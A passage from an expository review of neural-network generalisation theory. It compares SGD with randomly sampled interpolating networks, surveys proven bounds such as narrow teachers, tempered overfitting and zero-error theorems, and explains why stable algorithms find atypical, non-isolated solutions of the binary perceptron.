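Pakman and colleagues conclude that the typical interpolator approaches SGD's performance as the dataset grows. Their results clearly support this for growth from 30 to 300 images, over which SGD's average lead fell from about 23 points to 10. From 300 to 600 images, the average fell only to 8.5, and the lead grew in three of the six cases. Those increases were about one point or less, well within the variation between SGD runs, so they don't show that the trend has reversed. But the results don't show the lead heading towards zero either. With 600 images, SGD was still ahead in all six cases, by 6.7 to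 11.7 points.

A lead measured in percentage points also tends to shrink as both scores approach 100%. Comparing errors avoids this problem. For the base model on MNIST, full-batch gradient descent made 58% as many errors as the typical interpolator with 30 images, and 46% as many with 600. By this measure, its advantage grew for all three models on MNIST but shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

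The noise from small batches doesn't explain SGD's lead over the typical interpolator, because full-batch gradient descent has no such noise and beat SGD in 16 of 18 comparisons. For the base model on MNIST with 600 images, full-batch gradient descent scored 88.5%. The difference between the two gradient methods was as large as the difference between SGD and the typical interpolator. As in Peleg and Hein's experiments, the size of SGD's advantage depends on the training setup.

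Random interpolators still generalise far better than guessing, which would score 10%. With 30 images from MNIST, the base model's typical interpolator achieved about 40% of SGD's improvement over guessing, and with 600 it achieved about 91%. So with 600 images, the architecture and data account for most of SGD's success at this task, though the optimiser still makes a clear difference.

### Data size or network size?

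The amount of data alone can't explain why the studies disagree. Yang and colleagues used 250 images of digits and found the typical solution ahead by eight points. Pakman and colleagues used 300 images of digits and found SGD ahead by 6.5 to 14.9 points.

The networks differed much more than the datasets did. Yang's had 362 weights, or about 1.4 per training image, while Pakman's base model had about 250 per image. Several results suggest that SGD compares better with random sampling in wider networks. Peleg and Hein found that width helped only SGD, and in Yang's experiments the advantage of typical solutions shrank as width increased. In Pakman's experiments, SGD had a larger lead with the wider model than with the base model in five of six comparisons. On MNIST, however, full-batch gradient descent had a smaller lead with the wider model.

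There is also some theoretical support. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model, the volume hypothesis fails at large width and holds at large depth.

Random networks may benefit from width too. In Pakman's experiments, the wider model's typical interpolator beat the base model's in five of six cases, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Peleg and Hein found almost no such benefit. Pakman and colleagues attribute the two studies' different results to the particular networks and datasets used.

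The type of weight could also matter, since Yang used real-valued weights and Pakman used binary ones. A binary network can't make one connection slightly stronger than another or favour small weights, so some preferences that SGD might have in an ordinary network can't appear in the final weights. Madhow and Wang proved that random interpolators with real-valued weights can also generalise when a smaller network explains the data, but their theorem doesn't compare them with networks trained by SGD. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would need to vary the number of examples, the number of weights and the type of weight separately.

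Pakman and colleagues used at most 1% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Mingard and colleagues found a close match with 10,000 images, but they approximated the network as infinitely wide, and Peleg and Hein object that this approximation doesn't apply to practical networks. Pakman and colleagues chose binary networks to isolate geometric effects that are otherwise hard to measure, and don't present them as a model of large-scale training.

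### What test accuracy can show

A difference in test accuracy is good evidence that SGD isn't sampling from the posterior, because if it were, its scores would cluster around the same peak as those of the random interpolators. Equal accuracy would be much weaker evidence that SGD is sampling from the posterior, because many different functions can have the same score. Two networks that each label 75% of the test images correctly could disagree on half of the images if they make their errors on different ones. Mingard's comparison on CIFAR-10 is an example of similar accuracy with different errors. The Wang-Landau counts have the same limitation, since they group weight settings by score without identifying the functions those settings compute.

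Networks with similar test scores can also respond differently to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) used modular arithmetic to compare typical networks with those trained by AdamW, a widely used optimiser. After both kinds had learned the task, the researchers made them memorise new, noisy data. The typical networks then still scored about 95% on the original task, while the trained ones scored about 75%. This doesn't prove that they had computed different functions beforehand, because two sets of weights can compute the same function and still change differently under further training.

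Pakman and colleagues have a more basic objection to using the volume hypothesis as an explanation. Whether a solution "generalises well" depends on the test data as well as on the network and the training set. If a different rule labelled the test images but agreed with the original rule on the training images, the same interpolators would occupy the same volume but could score badly. They therefore see the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, which we can define without a test set.

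## What has been proved about smallest, typical and gradient-trained networks?

Guess and check is far too slow for realistic training sets, but it is easy to analyse because it uses the data only to decide when to stop. Proofs about it therefore cover much larger networks and datasets than the experiments do, though they rely on strong assumptions about the labels and the weights.

### How much data a random draw needs

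Suppose a random draw of the weights computes the target function with probability p. The target fits every training example, so guess and check stops there if it hasn't stopped already, usually within a few times 1/p guesses. The function it returns is therefore one of roughly 1/p candidates, none of which depends on the data. As before, a function with an error above ε fits N random examples with probability at most e^(−εN). The chance that any of the candidates is this bad and still fits is then at most about

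(1/p) × e^(−εN),

which becomes small once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε. Buzaglo and colleagues make this exact by allowing for the random number of guesses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned network has an error below ε if

N > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

For example, let p be 2^(−1,000), or about 1 in 10^301. Then ln(1/p) is 693, and about 14,200 examples are enough for an error below 5% with 99% confidence. Finding the network would take about 10^301 guesses on average, but the number of examples needed depends only on the logarithm of that number. Pakman and colleagues also credit Berchenko (2024) with this argument, for an equivalent "naive algorithm".

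The toy cases with 1,000 levels of complexity followed the same rule. Under the three priors, a random draw had an even chance of finding the target after 30, 122 and 512 labels, and each of these numbers is log2(1/p) for its prior.

The earlier theorem about individual functions gave each function an error bound that depended on its own prior probability. This guarantees little about a function drawn at random, which may well be very improbable. The new bound depends on the target's prior probability instead. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that choosing the most probable function that fits would require about as much data as drawing one at random.

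They also show that the share of the volume occupied by bad interpolators shrinks exponentially with N. In the example above, with 20,000 examples, interpolators with an error of 5% or more almost always occupy less than 10^(−21) of the interpolating volume.

### Narrow teachers and wide students

The bound is useful only if p isn't too small, and Buzaglo and colleagues show how redundancy can keep it large. Suppose 1,000-bit strings describe functions in a language where nothing after the first "END" has any effect. If a function has a 50-bit description, including the marker, the other 950 bits can take any values, so a random string describes that function with probability at least 2^(−50). Choosing the most probable *string* wouldn't favour short descriptions, because all strings are equally probable. Drawing strings at random wouldn't favour them either if each function had exactly one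 string.

Spare units in a wide network play the same role as the bits after "END". Suppose we draw the weights of one network, the student, and a smaller network, the teacher, computes the labels. The student has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, which makes 101,000 weights if we leave out constant terms. Each weight takes one of 16 values, including zero. The teacher has only 5 hidden units.

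The student computes the teacher's function if five of its units match the teacher's and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes the 500 weights leading into the five units and all 1,000 outgoing weights, but the other 99,500 weights can take any values. So p is at least 16^(−1,500), and about 42,000 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 99% confidence. A bound that counted every weight in the student would require about 2.8 million examples.

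The activation function must output 0 for an input of 0, as ReLU and tanh do. Extra width still raises the data requirement, because each spare unit has an outgoing weight that must be zero. In deeper networks, each spare unit raises the requirement more because it connects to every teacher unit in the next layer. The increase is smaller if each unit also has an adjustable scale, since setting the scale and constant term to zero switches off the whole unit. With such units, even a student whose width is the square of the teacher's needs little more data than the teacher's size would require.

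Nobody knows whether narrow teachers exist for real datasets. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how narrow a teacher would have to be for their bound to explain the performance of ResNet18, an image network with a test error of about 30% on the ImageNet photographs. The teacher would have to label the images perfectly with an eighth as many channels per layer as ResNet18, or about 241,000 weights. This is a strong assumption, given the error rate of the much larger ResNet18. They can't check it directly, because standard training might fail to find such a network even if it exists.

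When weights are real numbers, the probability of copying a teacher exactly is zero. Madhow and Wang therefore count near copies, in which each copied weight can vary within a small interval. Strongly negative constant terms keep the spare ReLU units at zero, so most of the other weights remain free. For a teacher of width w and depth d and a student of width W and depth D, they prove that the error falls roughly as wdWD/n, where n is the number of examples. The student has about W²D weights, so this bound is better than one based on counting weights when wd is much smaller than W. The factor d appears because the effects of small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer. The bound is better for teachers that are less sensitive to such changes.

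### Smallest and typical networks with noisy labels

These guarantees assume that the labels contain no errors. Harel and colleagues studied what happens when a teacher computes the labels and noise then flips a fraction e of them. An interpolator must fit the flipped labels as well. They compared the network with the fewest weights and a random draw, and proved that with enough data both have an error close to

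2e(1 − e)

on new examples with the same noise, if the flips are independent of the inputs. With 10% noise, the error is about 18%.

We would get the same formula if the fitted network reversed the teacher's answer at random on a fraction e of new inputs. It would be wrong if it reversed the answer and the label was clean, or if it kept the answer and noise had flipped the label. Each case has probability e(1 − e), so the total error would be 2e(1 − e). Measured against clean labels, the error would be e, or 10% in this example.

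| Share of labels flipped | Teacher's error on noisy labels | Smallest or typical interpolator, independent flips | Upper limit if flips depend on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 18.0% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 32.0% | 39.4% |
| 40% | 40% | 48.0% | 49.0% |

Researchers call this tempered overfitting, meaning that memorising the noise makes predictions worse, but not as bad as guessing. The last column comes from a more general theorem, which gives the limit as 1 − 2^(−H(e)), where H(e) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability e.

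*Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) proved the same limit of 2e(1 − e) for the shortest program that fits noisy data. A network could avoid the extra errors by computing the teacher's rule and storing a list of exceptions, but the proof shows why a list uses more bits than necessary. If noise has flipped 1,000 of 10,000 labels and identifying each exceptional input takes 20 bits, the list takes 20,000 bits.

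But the program only has to give the right answers on the 10,000 training inputs. A function that reverses answers at random with probability 10% matches the required pattern with probability about 2^(−4,690), since each input contributes 0.469 bits of entropy. If we number somewhat more than 2^4,690 pseudorandom functions, one of them will probably match, and its number takes about 4,700 bits. A program that uses this number is much shorter than one with a list, but it also reverses about 10% of the answers on new inputs.

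Harel and colleagues construct a similar network, in which one part computes the teacher's rule and another computes the flips. The smallest interpolator can be no larger than this network. A larger network's weight settings can include a copy of it, so at least a certain share of those settings must fit the data. In both cases, the learned network contains little more information about the training set than the flips require, and this limits its error.

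The theorems apply to unusual networks, with weights of 0 or 1, units that output 0 or 1, and at least 16 layers. For the random draw, some layers also need more than N^(3/4) spare units, while the total number of units must stay small compared with N. The total number of weights can be much larger than N. The number of examples must be much larger than the square of the number of inputs, but small enough that the same input rarely appears twice.

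Madhow and Wang allow ReLU units, real-valued weights and labels altered by an adversary, but their limit on the error is much looser. If a fixed share e of the labels is altered, the limit is roughly W × e, where W is the student's width. With a width of 100 and 1% of the labels altered, the limit is roughly 100%.

*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) proves that if a short program generated the data and the labels are clean, then among the networks that fit the data, the one with the shortest description generalises.

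In the toy example with a thousand levels, the simplest function that fits was often much better than a random draw. With noisy labels, the smallest network and a typical one do equally well, so we could not tell from an error of 18% which rule selected a network.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that random sampling does worse than gradient descent in one case. Alexander and colleagues chose the task of recovering a hidden matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, from weighted sums of its entries. A 5-by-5 matrix has 25 entries, so 15 independent sums leave ten independent combinations of entries undetermined. But if the matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row, nine numbers describe it completely, and 15 sums can be enough to recover it.

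The learner represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, optionally with an activation function between them. The depth is the number of weight matrices, and the width is the size of the layers between them. The test error depends on the combinations that the training data leave undetermined.

Guess and check gets worse as the width grows, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. In a network with two weight matrices and no activation function, each entry of the matrices' product is a sum of k terms, where k is the width. When k is large, the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Knowing 15 combinations of such numbers gives no information about the other ten, so fitting the data doesn't help. If the weights come from a bell curve, the remaining benefit of fitting the data falls at least as fast as 1/√k.

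This proof needs an antisymmetric activation, meaning that flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. Linear and tanh networks qualify, but ReLU networks don't. The prior must draw the weights independently from a symmetric distribution with mean zero, and scale them down in wider layers to keep the signals the same size. Alexander and colleagues also fix the threshold that the training loss must fall below. They acknowledge that guess and check might still succeed if this threshold were small enough for each width.

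An earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues shows that gradient descent succeeds where guess and check fails. It applies to linear networks with two weight matrices, provided that the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. From very small random starting weights, gradient descent reaches a low test error with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Starting this way biases it towards low-rank matrices, so the theorem does not show that gradient descent succeeds from other starting weights.

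Greater depth has the opposite effect on guess and check. A product of many random matrices usually stretches one direction far more than any other, so it is close to rank one. If such a matrix also fits suitable measurements of a rank-one target, it must be close to the target. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of failure falls in inverse proportion to depth.

The theorem about depth needs stronger assumptions. The network must be linear, and the hidden matrix must have rank one and a size of exactly one. The prior draws weights from a bell curve, then rescales them so that their product also has a size of one. Under these conditions, the prior strongly favours matrices like the hidden one. In experiments with 5-by-5 matrices, guess and check followed both trends, even with an activation that the theorems don't cover.

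The result on width is compatible with the narrow-teacher bound. Each spare unit in the student raises the amount of data the bound requires, so for any fixed dataset the guarantee disappears as the width grows without limit.

The scaling of the output also matters. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks whose output is an average over the units in the last hidden layer. They proved that, at a fixed depth, a Bayesian learner of infinite width can learn a family of functions from a moderate amount of data if and only if networks of moderate width can compute those functions closely. ("Moderate" means growing no faster than some power of the number of inputs.)

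If we divide the sum over hidden units by the square root of their number instead, the infinitely wide network acts like a fixed model that can't adapt its earlier layers. Such models need far more data to learn parity functions, which small networks can compute. Infinite width alone therefore doesn't make Bayesian learning fail. But Vaintrob and Hänni's learner penalises errors more heavily as the network gets wider, and they don't claim that ordinary training samples from its posterior.

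### Gradient descent with added noise

Some theorems do cover networks during gradient training, at the price of adding noise. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, analysed gradient descent with infinitely small steps and constant random disturbances to the weights. Training starts from a random draw from the prior, and a mild restraint keeps the weights from growing too large. A number β sets the strength of the noise, with larger values meaning less noise. If L₀ is the average training loss at the start, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the N training examples, the average gap between test error and training error is at most

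√((βL₀ + ln(1/δ)) / 2N).

This holds no matter when training stops or how many weights the network has. Even before training settles, the noise keeps the distribution of the weights from concentrating too much in a region with low prior probability.

A network that gives two possible labels equal probability has a loss of 0.69. If training starts from that loss with 50,000 examples, the gap is at most about 10 percentage points when β = 1,400 and δ = 1%. With β = 50,000, which makes the long-run distribution match an ordinary Bayesian posterior, the limit is 59 points, which is more than the 50% error from guessing. The guarantee is therefore informative only when training is very noisy, and it doesn't show that such training would fit the data well.

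### When random interpolators make no errors

The bounds so far allow a small error. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, December 2025) proved that the error can reach exactly zero with a finite amount of data.

Their proof counts dimensions. An exact numerical label gives one equation for the weights, and each new equation usually removes one dimension from the set of weights that fit. For instance, the cubic has four coefficients, so three points leave a one-dimensional family of solutions. But weights that compute the target satisfy every equation, so more data never shrinks the set they form. Once all the other solutions have fewer dimensions than this set, a random interpolator has probability zero of being one of them, just as a random point in a square has probability zero of lying on a given line. The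 number of examples this requires is at most

(number of weights) − (dimension of the set that computes the target) + 1.

Only one setting of the cubic's coefficients produces the straight line, so the set of such settings has dimension 0 and the formula gives five examples. Four distinct points are enough to determine a cubic, so the formula can slightly overstate how many examples are needed.

If the model is y = abx, with weights a and b, and the target is y = 6x, the solutions with ab = 6 form a curve, so the formula gives 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 examples. If we add a third weight to make y = abcx, the solutions form a surface and the formula gives 3 − 2 + 1, which is still 2, because the extra weight adds one dimension to both the model and the set of correct solutions. Yoshida and colleagues prove that in deep linear networks, a random interpolator needs at most one more example than the teacher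 has weights, however large the student is.

In nonlinear networks, the number of examples required grows with the student's width. For the earlier student with 1,000 hidden units and a teacher with 5, the threshold is 1,507 examples once we include constant terms, although the student has 102,001 weights. This is close to the 1,500 weights that had to match in the narrow-teacher bound, which required about 42,000 examples. Yoshida's theorem requires fewer because each label is an exact real number, which constrains the weights far more than a yes-or-no label does.

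The theorem requires that:

- the network is a smooth function of its weights and inputs, which allows tanh but not ReLU
- the weights stay within a bounded region
- the inputs come from a continuous distribution
- some setting of the student's weights computes the target exactly
- the labels contain no noise, and the network fits them exactly.

Yoshida and colleagues prove that the test loss is probably small, but not zero, for weights that are only close to an exact fit. In practice, more data might be necessary, because at limited precision a set with fewer dimensions can still have more volume around it than a set with more dimensions.

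One experiment tested the idea with LeNet on handwritten digits, using an estimate of the number of dimensions. The test losses were consistent with the predicted threshold. But most of these networks were trained with Adam, so the experiment largely relies on the assumption that training resembles random sampling. A gradient-free search reportedly gave similar results.

### What the models leave out

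Most of these theorems assume that the network fits every training example exactly, but many real networks stop training before then. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, don't need this assumption. They bound the average error of posteriors that allow some training loss, and their bounds apply to ReLU networks and to filling in missing entries of low-rank matrices.

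The guarantees also mostly concern inputs like the training data. Buzaglo and colleagues count a network as computing the target if it agrees with the teacher on every input that the data distribution can produce, so networks that differ from the target only on other inputs also add to p. A random draw could therefore have almost no test error even if, as in the earlier example, 99% of draws differ from the target on unusual inputs.

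Yoshida's theorem is an exception because it guarantees agreement on every input in the network's domain, but only for an exact fit to exact labels.

None of the theorems shows that ordinary SGD behaves like a random draw. Buzaglo and colleagues observe that an algorithm can generalise badly only if it has a substantial chance of landing in the tiny share of the volume occupied by bad interpolators. This is possible because an optimiser can favour a region that random sampling would almost never find. Such a region can also contain unusually good solutions. In perceptrons, which are very simple networks, efficient algorithms can reach atypical solutions.

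## When do learning algorithms miss the typical solutions?

A perceptron is a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and outputs yes if the sum is high enough. In the *binary* perceptron every weight is either −1 or +1, so n weights have 2^n possible settings. The model is too simple to recognise photographs, but its simplicity lets mathematicians prove which solutions are typical and that a large class of algorithms returns different ones.

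### One neuron with weights of plus or minus one

The training data are m random patterns, each a list of n numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (Some versions use coin tosses of −1 and +1 instead.) A setting w is a solution if every pattern g satisfies

(g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + gₙwₙ) / √n ≥ κ.

The number κ is the margin. When it is zero, the neuron only has to get the sign of the sum right. Requiring a positive sum for every pattern is equivalent to giving the patterns random yes-or-no labels, because reversing all the signs in a random pattern produces an equally random pattern. The task is therefore pure memorisation, as in the experiment with randomly labelled photographs.

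The constraint density, α = m/n, is the number of patterns per weight. The capacity is the density above which a large perceptron almost never has a solution. At zero margin, each pattern halves the average number of solutions, so the average is 2^(n−m), which suggests a capacity of 1. The true value is about 0.833, because a few unusual sets of patterns have so many solutions that they raise the average. Krauth and Mézard predicted this number in 1989 with a non-rigorous method, and mathematicians proved it more than three decades later, as Gong and Li (2026) recount in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*.

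The distance between two settings is the number of weights in which they differ. Suppose we fix one setting of 10,000 weights and then draw 5,000 random patterns that it satisfies at zero margin. Some of the sums will be only just positive. Changing a single weight shifts every sum slightly and turns about 32 of them negative on average. The chance that none turns negative is about 1 in 70 trillion. Changing more weights turns more sums negative, but there are also more ways to choose which weights to change.

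| Weights changed | Settings at that distance | Chance that a given one is a solution | Expected number of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^−14 | 1.4 × 10^−10 |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10^33 | 6.8 × 10^−45 | 1.9 × 10^−11 |
| 20 | 4.0 × 10^61 | 1.8 × 10^−63 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 3.6 × 10^87 | 7.8 × 10^−78 | 2.8 × 10^10 |

Our solution therefore probably has no other solution within 20 changes, although billions are 30 changes away. In larger perceptrons with the same density, the empty region still extends to changes in about 0.2% of the weights. A solution is *isolated* if every other solution differs from it in more than some fixed share of the weights.

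### Solutions that should be hard to find

Krauth and Mézard's analysis suggested that typical solutions lie in tiny, widely separated groups at every density below capacity. Later physicists went further and argued that each typical solution is completely isolated. Isolated solutions should be hard to find, because an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time tries only settings that fail until it happens to reach a solution. In some other problems with random constraints, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, the best known algorithms start to fail at about the density where only isolated solutions remain.

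Yet algorithms do solve the binary perceptron. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists two that provably work at zero margin. Kim and Roche's algorithm, which is based on majority votes, succeeds at densities below 0.005, and a more recent one by Li, Schramm and Zhou succeeds up to 0.1. In simulations, other algorithms succeed at densities much closer to capacity.

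In 2015 the physicist Carlo Baldassi and his collaborators proposed an explanation, which Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*. Besides the isolated solutions, there are dense clusters of solutions, and algorithms tend to find those. The clusters are so rare that a solution picked at random would almost never belong to one.

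Their main tool is the *local entropy* of a solution w, which counts the other solutions around it:

s(w, d) = (1/n) × ln(number of solutions that differ from w in a share d of the weights).

The local entropy can't exceed −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d), the value it would have if every setting at distance d were a solution. With 10,000 weights and d = 1%, this maximum is 0.056, or roughly 10^242 settings. Around a typical solution, the calculated local entropy is negative for small d. The logarithm of a positive whole number can't be negative, so Baldassi and colleagues take this to mean that there are no other solutions at those distances. Around a solution with some margin, the local entropy is positive at small distances and close to the maximum. If it keeps rising up to the distance at which most other solutions lie, physicists say the solution is in a wide flat region.

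Margin matters because it leaves room to change weights without breaking constraints. When the patterns consist of −1s and +1s and there are 10,000 weights, a margin of 0.1 means that every sum is at least 10 before we divide by √n. Changing one weight moves a sum by exactly 2, so we can change any five weights and still satisfy every constraint at zero margin. Such a solution has more than 8 × 10^17 others within a distance of five. Isolated solutions have almost no margin, because changing any one of their weights must break at least one constraint.

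A wide flat region contains far more solutions than the area around any one isolated solution, but isolated solutions in total vastly outnumber the solutions in that region.

### A rare cluster that majority votes can reach

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that such clusters exist at low density for patterns of −1s and +1s. Two solutions are neighbours if they differ in a single weight, and a cluster is all the solutions that can be reached from one another by moving between neighbours. If the density is low enough, there is almost always a cluster containing two solutions that differ in nearly all their weights, say 99%.

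They also proved that an algorithm can find a solution in such a cluster in a number of steps proportional to n². It works in rounds:

1. Set most of the weights to any values at all.
2. Set the next block of weights by majority vote. Each constraint votes for the value of each weight that would raise its own sum.
3. Find the constraints that are still doing worst, and let only those vote on the next, smaller block.
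4. Repeat until every constraint holds.

Abbe and colleagues show that the solutions are connected by changing one of the weights from the first step, running the votes again and filling the gap between the two results with further solutions. Repeating this builds a long chain of solutions.

Abbe and colleagues proved similar results for the *symmetric* perceptron, in which every sum must lie between −κ and κ. Earlier work had shown that nearly all its solutions are isolated, so the cluster contains only an exponentially small share of them. They expected the same of the original perceptron but couldn't prove it. Showing that algorithms can reach the cluster also didn't rule out that some algorithms find isolated solutions.

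### Why stable algorithms avoid isolated solutions

Gong, Huang, Li and Sellke took up this second point in April 2026. Their theorem is about *stable* algorithms, whose output hardly changes when the patterns change very slightly. To make this precise, they replace each number g in the patterns with

√(1 − η) × g + √η × g′,

where g′ is a fresh draw from the same bell curve. The new patterns are just as random as the old ones. The number η shrinks to zero as n grows, though more slowly than (ln n)/n. An algorithm is stable if, with probability approaching 1, the share of weights on which its two outputs differ also shrinks to zero. If the algorithm makes random choices, it makes the same ones in both runs.

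Kim and Roche's majority algorithm is stable in this sense. So is any algorithm that computes each weight as a polynomial in the pattern entries, if the degree is well below n/ln n and the outputs don't grow too large. Gong and colleagues expect the algorithms of Abbe and colleagues and of Li, Schramm and Zhou to be stable too, but haven't shown it.

Two theorems apply to perceptrons with Gaussian patterns, at any margin and any positive density. A stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If the algorithm finds some solution with probability approaching 1, the probability that this solution is isolated approaches 0.

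The proof starts from the fact that isolated solutions have almost no margin. After the small change to the patterns, an old isolated solution, or any setting near it, therefore satisfies all the new constraints with probability at most about one half. Suppose a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability S. Its new output must be close to its old one, so with probability about S, a small region around the old output contains exactly one solution to the new constraints.

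We can divide that region into two parts, each with a fair chance of containing a solution. Settings that are close together have similar sums, so a solution in one part can only make a solution in the other more likely. Both parts therefore contain a solution with probability at least 2S²/9. When they do, the region has at least two solutions, which happens with probability at most 1 − S. So 2S²/9 ≤ 1 − S, and S can't be above 0.842.

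The second result comes from applying the same reasoning to the absence of solutions. If one part of the region is empty, the other is more likely to be empty too. So if an algorithm often returned isolated solutions, a tiny change to the patterns would often leave no solutions near its old output. A stable algorithm's output can't move far after such a change, so the algorithm would fail. A stable algorithm that almost never fails must therefore almost never return isolated solutions.

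The 0.842 limit is weak for unreliable algorithms. The theorem doesn't rule out a stable algorithm that succeeds half the time and returns an isolated solution on every success. Gong and colleagues think the true limit is zero and leave the proof as an open problem.

Guess and check is reliable if we allow it unlimited time, and it returns typical solutions, so it can't be stable. After a slight change to the patterns, the old solution fails at least about half the time, and the next guess that fits is unrelated to it.

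### Why typical solutions are isolated

To conclude that reliable stable algorithms return atypical solutions, we also need to know that typical solutions are isolated. The calculation with 10,000 weights doesn't prove this, because it fixed a setting of the weights first and then drew patterns for which that setting is a solution. This procedure makes a set of patterns with twice as many solutions twice as likely to come up.

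The bias is harmless in the symmetric perceptron because the number of solutions stays close enough to its average. But in the original perceptron the number is usually exponentially smaller than the average, so the earlier proofs fail. Gong and Li found a way to avoid this problem in October 2026.

They needed to bound the share of solutions that have another solution nearby. This share is at most the sum, over all pairs of nearby settings σ and τ, of

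(1 if σ and τ are both solutions, otherwise 0) / Z,

where Z is the total number of solutions. The difficulty is the division by Z, which depends on the same patterns as σ and τ do.

Gong and Li replaced the fixed number of constraints with a random one, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean m. Each constraint allows some settings and forbids the rest. Because the number of constraints is Poisson, the number that allow exactly the settings in one collection is independent of the number that allow exactly those in any other.

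If σ is a solution, adding a constraint that allows σ can only remove other solutions. This makes τ less likely to remain a solution, and it increases 1/Z or leaves it unchanged. Because the two quantities move in opposite directions, the FKG inequality implies that the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. Summing over all σ then eliminates Z, so the proof doesn't depend on how much Z varies. Returning to exactly m constraints multiplies the bound by at most 3√m.

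The rest resembles the earlier calculation. If σ and τ differ in k weights, a single constraint has probability at least a constant times √(k/n) of allowing one and forbidding the other. The probability that every constraint allows both or forbids both is then at most e^(−c√(nk)), for some constant c. When k is a small enough share of n, this bound is small enough to offset the number of settings at distance k.

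The theorem holds at every positive density and margin, for any patterns whose entries are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, such as bell-curve draws or coin tosses. With probability at least 1 − e^(−c√n), all but a share e^(−c√n) of the solutions have no other solution within δn changes, where c and δ are positive constants that don't depend on n. Every solution in the cluster that Abbe and colleagues found has another solution one change away, so the whole cluster is a vanishing share of the solutions.

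Gong and Li combined their theorem with the one on stable algorithms to show that, for patterns drawn from a bell curve, every stable algorithm that succeeds with probability approaching 1 returns an atypical solution with probability approaching 1. All 2^n settings have the same prior probability, so the posterior is uniform over the solutions. Such an algorithm is therefore very far from sampling the posterior.

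### How dense must the patterns be before algorithms fail?

If algorithms depend on wide flat regions, they should fail when those regions break up. Baldassi and colleagues calculate a density of training examples, somewhat below capacity, above which the local entropy of even the best-placed solutions no longer rises steadily with distance. In their simulations of a binary perceptron with 1,000 weights, none of three algorithms found solutions above this density, and one designed to seek dense regions began to fail almost exactly at it.

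This is good evidence of a connection, but only for the algorithms they tried. Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023) looked for a more exact match in *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*. At low density, their formula for the local entropy, which they proved under one unproved assumption, indicates that wide regions exist when

κ ≥ 1.429 × √(α / ln(1/α)).

At a density of 0.01, this gives a κ of about 0.067, although solutions exist down to a κ of about 10^−30. The best proven algorithm needs a κ of at least a constant times √α, which is larger by a factor that grows slowly as the density falls. Between these two thresholds, either better algorithms exist or the local entropy does not reliably indicate where algorithms work.

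In *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (January 2026), Barbier counted solutions that belong to long chains, in which each solution differs only slightly from the last. According to this calculation, which uses statistical physics and is not a proof, chains exist only below a critical density, where local algorithms can reach them. Harder tasks have chains of more robust solutions that lie closer together.

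### An atypical solution need not be the simplest

Most measures of simplicity are the same for every solution of the binary perceptron, so a preference for simple solutions, by those measures, can't explain why training would miss the typical ones. Every solution has n weights and the same sum of squares, and all settings of the weights are equally probable under the prior.

Program length does distinguish them, but the majority algorithm doesn't consistently find solutions with short programs. Its first step can give most of the weights any values, about seven eighths of them at zero margin and a density of 0.0001. If we set all of these to +1, a short program plus the values of the remaining eighth describes the result. If we set them by tossing coins, a description almost always has to list them one by one. The algorithm works equally well either way, and both results lie in rare, well-connected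 clusters. So this algorithm favours solutions with many neighbours, and whether they are also simple depends on how we start it.

### Weights that can vary continuously

Most neural networks have real-valued weights. Baldassi and colleagues studied a perceptron with such weights, keeping the sum of their squares fixed. Its solutions form a single connected region when the margin is zero or more, so the researchers used negative margins, which let the neuron get each pattern wrong by up to a set amount and make the set of solutions much more irregular.

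By their calculations, no typical solution of this model is isolated, because each has an exponentially large volume of others around it at every distance. Solutions with more margin still lie in denser regions, and those regions still break up at some density. But SGD and the algorithm that seeks dense regions both kept finding solutions past that density, apparently up to capacity.

The argument that reliable algorithms must avoid typical solutions therefore doesn't carry over to continuous weights in this form, because an algorithm has no need to avoid typical solutions if they aren't isolated. Gong and colleagues leave open whether stable algorithms can find suitably defined isolated solutions in this model. SGD may still favour atypical solutions for other reasons. For example, the loss it minimises is lower for solutions with a larger margin, whereas a random draw favours no solution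 over another.

### Networks with a hidden layer

In *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 1,000 trainable weights and one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, using data with random labels. They explored it with a Monte Carlo method that takes long steps through weight space and favours settings with low loss. A "temperature" controls how strongly the method favours them.

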